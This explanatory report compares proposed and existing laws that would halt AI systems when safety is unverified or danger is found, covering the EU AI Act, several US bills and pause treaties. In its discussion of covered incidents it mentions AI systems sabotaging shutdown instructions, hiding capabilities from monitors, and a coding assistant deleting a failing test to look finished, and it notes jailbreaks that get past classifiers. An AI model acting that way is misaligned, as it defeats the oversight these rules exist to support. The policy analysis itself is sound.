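# Mandatory shutdown of AI systems after failed safety verification: design options and how often the default would fire

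## What is a rule that shuts down AI when safety is not verified?

A mandatory shutdown rule requires an AI system to stop running unless it has passed safety verification. Safety verification is a check, against a stated standard, of whether the system is safe enough for a stated use. Shutdown is the default, so the system must stop even if no official has decided that it is dangerous.

Most such rules are still proposals. The law professor Oren Perez surveyed 40 laws, policies and other instruments of AI governance in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found only seven with binding requirements about stopping a system (*The Law of Stop*, 2026). The US Congress has enacted no such requirement, but by early December 2026 it had three serious proposals on advanced AI to consider, which the journalists Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).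 All three would let the government block dangerous models, and one, the MONITOR Act, would forbid the release of an advanced model without prior approval.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A statute needs a threshold that lawyers can apply, so drafters usually measure the computing used in training. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a policy proposal from the company that makes the Claude models, covers developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill still in committee in late November, sets its threshold at $100 million of training compute at cloud prices. Both thresholds use computing as a proxy for danger. Anthropic concedes that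 dangerous models may come to need less computing, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make more sense.

Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model does its tasks well. The weights can be copied like any other file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model, so switching off the developer's servers does not stop copies elsewhere from running.

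In a capability evaluation, testers give a model tasks and score the results to find out what it can do. In red-teaming, they deliberately attack the model to find out how it goes wrong. The AI Kill Switch Act defines red-teaming as structured testing that simulates real-world conditions in a controlled environment and uses adversarial methods to find flaws, including harmful outputs.

Safeguards are measures that keep a capable model from doing harm. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, or add a classifier, a smaller program that screens requests before they reach the model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers diverted requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, as Perez recounts. A jailbreak is a way around the safeguards, often just an unusual phrasing of the request. The US government cited a jailbreak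 that same month when it issued the directive that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and the related model Mythos 5 from all users.

In a shutdown rule, "safe" can describe the model alone or the model with its safeguards. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), a blueprint for federal law, calls for government evaluators to assess capabilities, safeguards, and the risk that remains when the two are combined. A jailbreak doesn't make a model unsafe if it lacks the dangerous skill, but it may if the model has the skill and passed verification only because of its classifiers. In that case, a verification from March could be out of date by April.

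### The parts of the rule

Take an invented rule for an invented model that is already in public use:

> The developer must show by 1 March that its model gives no material help with making a biological weapon. If it does not, it must take the model out of service. The Secretary of Commerce may extend the date once, by 30 days. The developer may restart the model once it meets the standard.

The claim to be verified is "no material help with making a biological weapon". It is deliberately narrow, because nobody could test the claim that a general-purpose model is safe in every respect. Such a claim is usually made in a safety case, which *Safety Cases* (2024) defines as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. Because the setting is part of the claim, a model that vetted biologists use on a closed network may need a different safety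 case from the same model on a public website.

The invented rule doesn't define how much help is "material". Real drafts have the same gap. Anthropic's framework refers to a model that will "materially contribute" to significant death, injury or damage. The law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the company has since circulated a draft bill that defines the harm as over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Those numbers set how bad the outcome must be, but a tester also needs a figure for how much a model has to add to a would-be attacker's chances.

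The burden of proof lies on the developer in the invented rule. Whoever carries it loses if the evidence does not settle the matter.

The rule also needs a deadline and a default outcome that applies if the deadline passes. Without the default, the deadline is only a target. The default can favor either the developer or the government. OpenAI's blueprint would require the most capable models to be evaluated before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. If CAISI does not finish in time, the developer may release the model without penalty. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary with the same title as the blueprint, observes that the requirement is therefore only as binding as CAISI's capacity allows. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the default favors the government. A developer under an emergency order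 may ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile, and the request counts as denied if the Secretary has not ruled within five days.

The action in the invented rule, "take the model out of service", could mean a pause (stopping operation for a time), isolation (cutting off the model's connections and users) or destruction (deleting the weights and every copy). Here it means a pause, because the rule provides for a restart. The AI Kill Switch Act requires a developer under an emergency order to preserve the weights, which rules out destruction as an immediate response.

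The rule needs to specify who can grant exceptions. Here, the Secretary of Commerce can grant one 30-day extension. Without the words "once" and "30 days", an official under pressure could renew the extension indefinitely, and the default shutdown would never take effect.

Drafters most often neglect the last part, the condition for restarting. Perez found that none of the 40 instruments fully specifies when operation may resume, and the AI Kill Switch Act contains no restart condition. The invented rule allows a restart "when it has met the standard", but if no available test can show that the standard is met, the pause continues indefinitely.

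### Four outcomes and two wordings

Applying the rule requires a numerical standard. Suppose an outside assessor gives volunteers a harmless laboratory task that resembles one step in making a weapon. One group has the model and the other has only the open internet. About 20% of people succeed without the model, and to pass, the model must raise that rate by less than 5 percentage points. Because chance affects any trial, the assessor calculates a 95% confidence interval for the increase, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. The model passes if the whole interval is below 5 points and fails if the whole interval is above 5. If the interval includes 5, the result is inconclusive.

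The rule as written means "stop unless verified", whereas the wording "if the Secretary finds that the model gives material help, the developer must take it out of service" would mean "stop if found dangerous".

| Outcome on 1 March | What the assessor has | Stop unless verified | Stop if found dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 1,500 people per group; 20% succeed without the model, 21% with it; range −2 to +4 points | Model runs | Model runs |
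| Fail | 75 people per group; 15 succeed without, 36 with; range +14 to +42 | Model stops | Model stops |
| Inconclusive | 75 people per group; 15 succeed without, 18 with; range −9 to +17 | Model stops | Model runs |
| Missed | Planned for 75 per group; only 40 of the 150 people have finished | Model stops | Model runs |

The two wordings have the same result whenever the trial settles whether the system is safe. They differ only in the last two rows, where that question is unanswered and "stop unless verified" requires a shutdown, just as it would if the system had been proven dangerous. "Unverified" covers all three outcomes other than a pass, and readers can easily take it to mean "dangerous" when it may mean only that the assessor was short of staff.

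Both wordings can lead to errors. In the inconclusive row, the model's true effect could be zero, in which case "stop unless verified" would shut down a system that was safe enough (a false stop). The true effect could also be 15 points, in which case "stop if found dangerous" would leave a dangerous model in public use because the trial was too small to detect the danger.

Trial size also matters. With 75 people per group, the assessor can detect a large danger, as the second row shows, but could almost never clear a harmless model. If 15 people had succeeded in each group, the range would still run from about −13 to +13 points and the result would be inconclusive. Even with equal success rates, the trial would need roughly 500 people per group before the whole range fell below 5 points. Showing that an effect is small generally takes far more data than showing that it is large, so a rule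 that requires proof of a small effect will produce more inconclusive results than its drafters may expect.

The wording also changes who benefits from delay. Under "stop if found dangerous", a developer with something to hide benefits from a slow, small trial. Under "stop unless verified", that developer has a strong reason to hurry, and an official who wants the model shut down can just wait for the deadline to pass.

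Anthropic's framework tries to deal with this by listing the failures separately. The agency could act if the developer had not completed a required evaluation, if the evaluator was not independent or qualified, if the evaluator lacked the time or access to do the job properly, or if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. None of these would stop a model automatically. The agency could seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem, and only in extreme cases could it seek limits on models already in use. But none of the four grounds covers a qualified evaluator who had ample time and full access and still could not settle the question. In that case, shown in the third row of the table, the model would keep running.

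The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower than either invented wording. Its emergency power requires a finding that a "covered incident" has occurred, such as sabotage of a shutdown instruction, or unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people. The definition excludes anything that happens during red-teaming or other structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the security breach that prompted the bill, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, began in such a test. In the example, even the clear failure in the second row would not give the Secretary grounds for an emergency order.

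### Proving safety and proving danger

The two wordings reflect a disagreement about who should bear the burden of proof when no one knows whether a system is safe. *Taking control* (2023) argues that the developer should, because people who run dangerous experiments must ordinarily give evidence that the risk is acceptable, and there is no reason to exempt AI. It criticises company policies built around tests for dangerous capabilities because they let developers keep scaling up until the danger has already arrived. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes a procedure in which a regulator sets risk thresholds and the developer provides technical evidence about the model, as well as evidence about its own information security, capacity to respond to emergencies and other organisational practices. Requiring developers to demonstrate safety may also encourage them to release models in phases, as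 *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests, and phased release makes oversight easier.

Current proposals that take this approach include the MONITOR Act and a charter scheme from Representative Pramila Jayapal. Jayapal's scheme, which is not yet a bill, would require high-risk systems to demonstrate safety in isolated government facilities before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

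Anthropic's draft bill puts the burden of proof on the government. According to Baker Botts, only the Department of Commerce could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge that the model poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the scale given above. This protects against arbitrary or political stops, a recurring concern in Anthropic's earlier framework. The drawback is that the developer benefits when evidence is weak, even if it is weak because nobody has looked hard enough.

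*Taking control* (2023) advocates making developers prove safety but concedes that AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety, which is the most awkward fact for its case. Khan wrote in June 2026 that the field still had no agreed methods for evaluating even biological and chemical weapons capability. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that tests of behaviour remain much better at showing that a capability is present than at showing that a hidden property is absent. Advocates can reply that this is why the burden belongs on the developer, because nobody should run a system that nobody can show is safe. That reply is consistent, but it commits them to stopping a great many systems, some of them harmless.

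How much the choice of wording matters depends on how often checks end by their deadline in a clear pass or a clear fail. If nearly every check did, the two rules would do almost the same thing. If most checks ended late or without an answer, "stop unless verified" would in practice stop most of the models it covers.

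## Which rules require proof of safety before an AI system may run?

Few rules require an AI system to pass a safety check before it runs. More often, a rule requires the developer to do something before release, such as assess the risks, file a report or submit the model for testing. Once the developer has done that, the model can run, even if the testing was inconclusive or went badly.

### The European Union's AI Act

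The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment before they go on the market. In this procedure, the provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) has to show that the system meets requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mostly on its purpose and hardly at all on how capable it is. The category covers AI that acts as a safety component in products such as lifts, machinery and medical devices, and AI for eight listed fields, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, hiring, policing and the courts.

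In most cases the provider assesses its own compliance. For seven of the eight fields listed in the EU AI Act, Article 43 requires the provider to check its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. In biometrics, the eighth field, a provider that has not fully applied official technical standards must go to a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a national authority. AI inside a regulated product goes through the procedure the product already faces, which often involves a notified body too.

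A system may not lawfully go on sale without a conformity assessment. The Act sets no deadline for notified bodies, and a provider cannot sell while it waits for a certificate. If the evidence is inconclusive, a notified body can demand more, run its own tests or refuse the certificate. Self-assessment has no such protection, because the provider judges its own evidence and has a commercial reason to accept it.

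Certificates also expire after at most four years in the listed fields and five years for products, and a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. Article 46 allows a national authority to let a particular system run for a limited time before its assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health.

Once a system is in use, the Act relies on people noticing problems. Article 14 requires a design that lets a human overseer halt the system safely, with a stop button or something similar, but it doesn't specify when anyone must do so. Under Article 20, the provider must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall its system if it has reason to consider that the system breaks the Act's requirements. Under Article 26(5), the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must suspend use and inform the provider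 and the regulator if it has reason to consider that normal use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

These thresholds are fairly low. If a hospital uses its triage software as the manual directs and notices that it keeps ranking chest pain as minor, the hospital has to stop using it without waiting to learn the cause. The case is harder when a provider discovers, a year after launch, that one of its safety tests was too small to be conclusive. The Act leaves it to regulators and courts to decide whether missing evidence is itself a "reason to consider" that something is wrong.

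Regulators have their own powers under Articles 79 to 82:

- Article 79 lets a national market surveillance authority evaluate a system that it has sufficient reason to think risky. If the system breaks the Act, the authority orders the operator to fix, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the operator does not, the authority restricts or bans the system in its own country. The ban counts as justified if no other member state and no one at the European Commission objects within three months.
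- Article 80 covers providers that avoided the high-risk rules by declaring their system harmless. The authority can re-examine that claim and impose the full requirements.
- Article 81 sends disputes between countries to the Commission. If it upholds a national ban, the other member states must act too.
- Article 82 applies to systems that comply fully with the Act and still present a risk. The authority can order the operator to remove the risk, so a pass gives no permanent protection.

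All four start when a regulator has grounds for suspicion. The Act's rule therefore changes when a system is sold, from "stop unless verified" to something close to "stop if found dangerous". After that, the closest thing to a default stop is Article 83, which lets an authority take a system off the market if its declaration, CE mark or documentation is missing and the provider doesn't correct this.

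General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, need no approval before release. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, test it adversarially, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request risk reduction only if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", which an inconclusive evaluation will rarely do. A provider that refuses a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

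The EU requires the least advance proof of safety for the models that most people writing shutdown rules worry about. EU legislators have also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, so these stricter rules are law but do not yet apply.

### California's vetoed bill

The American debate about requiring proof of safety before release largely began with SB 1047, a bill that California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. As The Washington Post reported in *California Lawmaker Unveils Landmark AI Bill*, the bill would have required companies to test their most powerful models for unsafe behavior, protect them against hacking and build them so they could be shut down completely.

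In the final version, a developer had to assess before release whether its model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from an attack on critical infrastructure. The bill forbade release if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, but nobody had to approve the developer's assessment. If the assessment was inconclusive, the developer could decide that the remaining risk was reasonable, release the model and defend the decision later if the state attorney general sued. A developer that skipped the assessment would have broken the law, but the model would have kept running until a court intervened.

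Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that the state should act before a catastrophe happens, but objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost, even though smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

California then took a lighter approach, and other states followed. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Tam's *United States*, a summary for businesses, reports that California's law has applied since January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will add yearly independent audits in 2028. A developer can comply with these laws while releasing a model that no one has verified.

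### Taking part without passing: S.2938

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S.2938) would bar anyone from deploying a covered AI system without complying with a federal testing program. This resembles a "stop unless verified" rule but is not one. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill in September 2025. It covers systems whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The Department of Energy would have 90 days from enactment to set up the program, and fines for violations would start at $1 million a day.

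The developer must join the program and hand over whatever the department requests, including code, training data and weights, according to LegisLetter's summary of the bill, *S. 2938*. The department would attack the model with jailbreaks, run classified and blind tests, and report the results to the developer. The conditions for deployment don't include passing these tests, so a developer that cooperated fully and received an alarming report could still release the model without breaching them.

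The consequences of a missed check depend on who missed it. A developer that withholds its model's weights is not allowed to deploy the model. If the department falls behind with its testing, a developer that has supplied everything the department requested still complies and can run its model. An inconclusive result does not change whether a model is allowed to run.

The bill makes more sense as a way to gather evidence for a stricter law. Within 360 days the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan that includes test results and recommendations on standards or licensing. The department would also prepare containment measures and options for extreme cases, including nationalisation. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

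Even the bill's mandatory participation went further than Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was asking for when Biometric Update published *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* in October 2025. Amodei wanted developers to disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk.

### Approval before release: the MONITOR and SAFE AI bills

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further by requiring the developer to get permission from a new regulator within the Commerce Department. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime. Independent verification organisations, outside bodies that assess developers or their models, would do the testing. A developer could therefore have to wait for both a tester and the regulator.

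The most important detail in a licensing bill may be what happens when the regulator hasn't answered, since that may turn out to be the most common outcome. Hashim and colleagues report no deadline for MONITOR and no rule about silence, so that question remains open. In US law generally, when a statute requires approval, silence has the effect of a refusal unless the statute provides otherwise. The developer could ask a court to order a decision because of unreasonable delay, but it could not release the model while it waited. A clause deeming an application approved after 60 days would reverse this and leave MONITOR close to OpenAI's blueprint, under which a slow evaluator cannot hold up a release.

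Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the Trump administration's current approach a de facto licensing system, and Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR would in effect formalise it. As of October 2026, the administration had not published the framework behind this approach, and Conner listed the question of which models it covers as open. Neither developers nor anyone trying to hold the government to its own rule can therefore tell in advance what an inconclusive test would lead to.

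The SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. The earlier test matters because a developer may give a model access to its own systems months before the public sees it. But it would not have prevented the OpenAI breach that prompted the AI Kill Switch Act, because that breach began during such an evaluation.

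The draft appears to contain two tests. According to Hashim and colleagues, models must meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous. An inconclusive check stops a model only if the first test controls. The sponsors' descriptions support both readings. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a release from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, Maloy argues that companies should be able to show that they have done their homework before their models are widely used, while Jacobs speaks of emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

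Most of the draft SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment, but its emergency power would start almost at once. Until the standards are in place, the Act would operate mainly as a "stop if found dangerous" rule.

The draft also allows CAISI to limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, or how much it puts into developing them, and to require a set level of human oversight. CAISI can do so without proof that a particular model is dangerous. Partly for this reason, Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of the three current bills. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, has no binding federal safety standards.

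Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed another variant, in a framework that is not yet a bill. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write the standards, and independent auditors would verify before release that developers meet them, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

### Amodei's outline of 30 November 2026

By late 2026 Amodei wanted a federal law that went well beyond disclosure. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) proposes five principles for it: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and limits on the pace of frontier development generally. Three of them could stop a model, each in a different way.

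Under the testing principle, government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language summary, reports that regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. As summarised, regulators could use this power only after a finding of danger, so an inconclusive test would not let them block a model.

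The principle on pace comes closer to requiring proof. An agency would set capability thresholds and could block a model that crossed one without a matching improvement in safety. If testers could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it would presumably run. If they knew that it had, but could not tell whether its safeguards were good enough, the agency would have grounds to block it. Amodei proposes no figures for the thresholds.

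The speed limit does not depend on a test result. For an initial 60 to 90 days, developers could not use a much more capable new model to help develop the next generation of frontier models, except in safety work. This default would fire for every such model, harmless or dangerous, and would end automatically unless an agency extended it. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI called the proposed waiting periods "too fast", as Common Dreams reports in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

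According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei wants compliance to be mandatory, as it is in aviation and medicines, and had already used the US aviation regulator as a model in June. But his outline is less strict than aviation rules. An aircraft maker must obtain a certificate before putting a new design into service, and it is not enough that inspectors found no fault.

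Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, object that no one knows how to determine a model's future dangers reliably. Common Dreams reports their fear that developers would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". This is a serious problem for any power that can be used only after a finding of danger. Licensing avoids it only if the licensor refuses every system it cannot verify; a lenient licensor would give the kind of approval that Westover and Sheffield fear. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory testing and auditing but doubts that they would constrain developers much. He points out that the major laboratories already test before release and that a company could game a risk report if it wanted to.

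Other critics doubt that Anthropic will support its chief executive's ideas in Congress. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, notes that the only federal bill the company has promoted is its own October draft, which put the burden of proof on the government. Hashim (2026) judged that draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, and said it arguably made dangerous releases harder to prevent. The outline contains no bill text to support or oppose, so we can't tell from it whether the company has changed its position.

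### The rules compared

| Rule | What the developer must show | To whom | By when | Inconclusive check | Missed check | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system meets the Act's requirements | Usually itself; sometimes a notified body | Before sale or use | Self-assessor decides; notified body can refuse | No lawful sale | Law, but duties postponed |
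| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | It has evaluated and reduced the risks | European Commission | Continuing duty | Model runs | Model runs; fine possible | In force |
| SB 1047 | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | Itself, and a court if sued | Before release | Developer decides | Breach of law; state can sue | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| S.2938 | It has taken part in testing | Department of Energy | Before deployment | Model runs | No deployment if the developer is at fault | In Senate committee at last report, mid-2026 |
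| MONITOR Act | Enough to win approval | Commerce Department regulator | Before release | No release without approval | No release, unless silence counts as approval | New Senate bill, 3 December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | The model meets federal standards | Government evaluators | Before internal use or release | Depends on which test controls | Depends on which test controls | Discussion draft, 2 December 2026 |
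| Outline of 30 November 2026 | Above a threshold, safety to match capability | Agency or licensed testers | Before training, internal use or release | Depends on which question is open | Not specified | Proposal without bill text |

The dates for the two newest texts come from congressional releases that Targeted News Service carried, one from Schiff's office and one from Beyer's. Both bills will lapse if they have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

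The next Congress will be friendlier to requiring proof of safety before release. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, and Cantwell could return as chair of the committee that received S.2938. But most Senate legislation needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. President Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry and bristled at anything that might hinder it, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A law that makes proof a condition of release will therefore need Republican votes, and the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three current frontier bills with a Republican backer.

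The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Neither measure relies on case-by-case proof of safety, so no test result could end the pause.

### Treaties for a verified pause

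Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz takes this as an objection to a unilateral pause, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Several groups have proposed treaties for such a pause, but none is in force.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is one of the most detailed drafts. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, and describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². They would also gather AI chips in declared facilities. Inspectors could visit these facilities, measure power and network use, and rerun a sample of the declared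 computing jobs to check the declarations.

If those methods could not adequately show that the chips were not doing forbidden work, the state would have to switch them off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. This applies "stop unless verified" to hardware. It avoids the worst difficulty of the domestic bills, because inspectors can tell whether a chip is running much more easily than whether a model is safe. It would still shut down data centers that were doing only permitted work but were too hard to monitor.

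Under the draft, failure to confirm compliance is enough reason to turn off chips, but it does not by itself justify an attack. Other states could take protective action against secret development, potentially including sabotage or military force, where they had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence.

Nuclear treaties offer a milder precedent. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard safeguards agreement, the agency's board can report a state to the UN Security Council if inspectors cannot verify that the state has not diverted nuclear material to weapons. The board needs no proof of cheating, but its report does not shut anything down, and the Security Council has to decide what to do next. If an AI treaty copied this arrangement, disputes about American or Chinese compliance would go to the Security Council, where both countries hold a veto.

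## Who can order an AI system stopped, and how is the order reviewed and lifted?

Under a "stop if found dangerous" rule, an AI system keeps running until an official decides that something is wrong. The rule therefore has to specify who that official is, what they must find, who reviews the decision and what ends the stop. Existing law specifies little of this. Of the 40 instruments Perez surveyed, even the seven with binding stop requirements do not fully cover how the people involved should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when operation may resume.

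Coordination matters because several parties usually control a running system. One company may have trained the model, another may host it, and a third may have built the product customers use, so stopping the system at one company can leave it running at another. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face's defenders had stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own systems four days later. Preservation matters because investigators need the weights and operating logs to work out what happened, and a developer that has deleted them cannot put the system back into service.

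Perez also had two language models independently code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. He kept 1,213 of them and found no stop in roughly 80%. Where someone could have stopped the system but nobody did, the missing element was mostly legal authority for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly the technical means for physical harms and for agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because they depend on judgments about what could have happened but did not. Still, the pattern suggests that a new emergency power would do little about agents unless developers also had to build the means of stopping them.

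US officials have so far improvised. The executive order on frontier AI that President Trump signed in June 2026 does not specify who may order a halt, and the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5 a week later. The AI Kill Switch Act, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and Anthropic's draft bill would each create a dedicated power to order a halt. The proposals differ on how much the government must establish beforehand and whether a judge must approve.

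### An order after an incident

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order an AI system stopped, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could veto an order. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in July 2026. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends, according to Broadband Breakfast.

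The emergency power in the House AI "Kill Switch" bill applies only after the Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred. It is narrower than the power to shut down or restrict risky models that Baeza Garcia (2026) described in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.

However, the list of covered incidents is broad. It includes sabotage of a shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage, and a system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring mechanism. It also includes any "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines as the pursuit of a goal that the developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this definition covers a coding assistant that deletes a failing test to make its program look finished. Any order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy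 of the incident, which is the main protection against absurd results. For example, the Secretary can suspend particular accounts and leave the rest of the service running.

The bill also leaves gaps in coverage. It covers a developer only if the developer offers the technology to third parties and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. This excludes a company that keeps its only powerful system for its own staff. If "such technology" means the particular model rather than the developer's models in general, the bill also excludes every model in the year of its release.

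The Secretary doesn't have to give notice or hold a hearing before issuing an order. The developer must then, as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and telemetry (the records of the system's operation), notify users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary verifies compliance by audit, inspection or other forensic review. Defying an order can cost up to $20 million a day. The longest delay may come before the order, since a developer has 15 days to report an incident it knows about. Unless the Secretary learns of the incident some other way, the emergency power could go unused for two weeks.

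### How silence keeps the order in force

Suppose the Secretary orders a model shut down at noon on Monday, 1 March. The AI Kill Switch Act would then give the developer these options:

1. Until noon on Wednesday, 3 March, the developer may petition for reconsideration. The petition goes to the same Secretary who issued the order.
2. The petition does not stay the order, so the model remains off while the Secretary considers it.
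3. If the developer filed at the last moment, the Secretary has until Monday, 8 March, to answer.
4. If no answer comes by then, the law treats the silence as a refusal.
5. The developer may ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review the order until 30 April. The 60 days run from the order, not from the refusal.

An official must decide to issue the order, but it can stay in force without any further decision. This is a second default that can fire through inaction, like the shutdown that follows a missed verification under a "stop unless verified" rule. If the developer filed logs showing that an engineer, not the model, had disabled the shutdown command, and nobody at the department opened the file for five days, the order would remain in force just as if the Secretary had studied the logs and rejected them. The bill requires a report to Congress on the determination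 behind the order, but it does not require the Secretary to give the developer written reasons for issuing the order or refusing to lift it.

The clause does help the developer in one way. Federal courts generally won't hear a challenge to an agency's order from a party whose request for reconsideration is still pending at the agency. Without a deadline, the department could keep a developer out of court for months by not answering, but a deemed refusal lets the developer sue on the sixth day. The Natural Gas Act has a similar clause with a 30-day limit. The federal energy regulator used to get around that limit by issuing orders that only gave itself more time, which kept landowners out of court while pipeline companies built across their land. The D.C. Circuit ended this practice in 2020.

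A developer may reach the D.C. Circuit quickly, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to decide. The court can suspend an agency's order while it considers a case, but the developer has to persuade it to do so, and the model stays off in the meantime.

### An order before an incident

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day as Lieu's bill. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. The revised bill, as summarized by Trahan in November, would preserve state laws that are more protective, though her office had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill still lets the government block dangerous models. The July text sets out the emergency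 power in far more detail than Lieu's bill.

The July text lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives weapons assistance that is not publicly available, evades control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A test result that points to an imminent danger can be enough, even if no such incident has happened yet. The power also covers training and internal use, so it is broader than Lieu's bill before a developer has released anything.

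The order comes in two stages. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before the department has completed a technical assessment. The developer ordinarily gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent, and must then explain why in writing. The developer has ten days to request an expedited hearing. The Secretary must give the developer the information behind the order, then hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The hearing isn't fully independent, because the Secretary can appoint the hearing officer.

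A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To keep the model off longer, the Secretary needs a final order, which requires a full written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew the final order any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that date.

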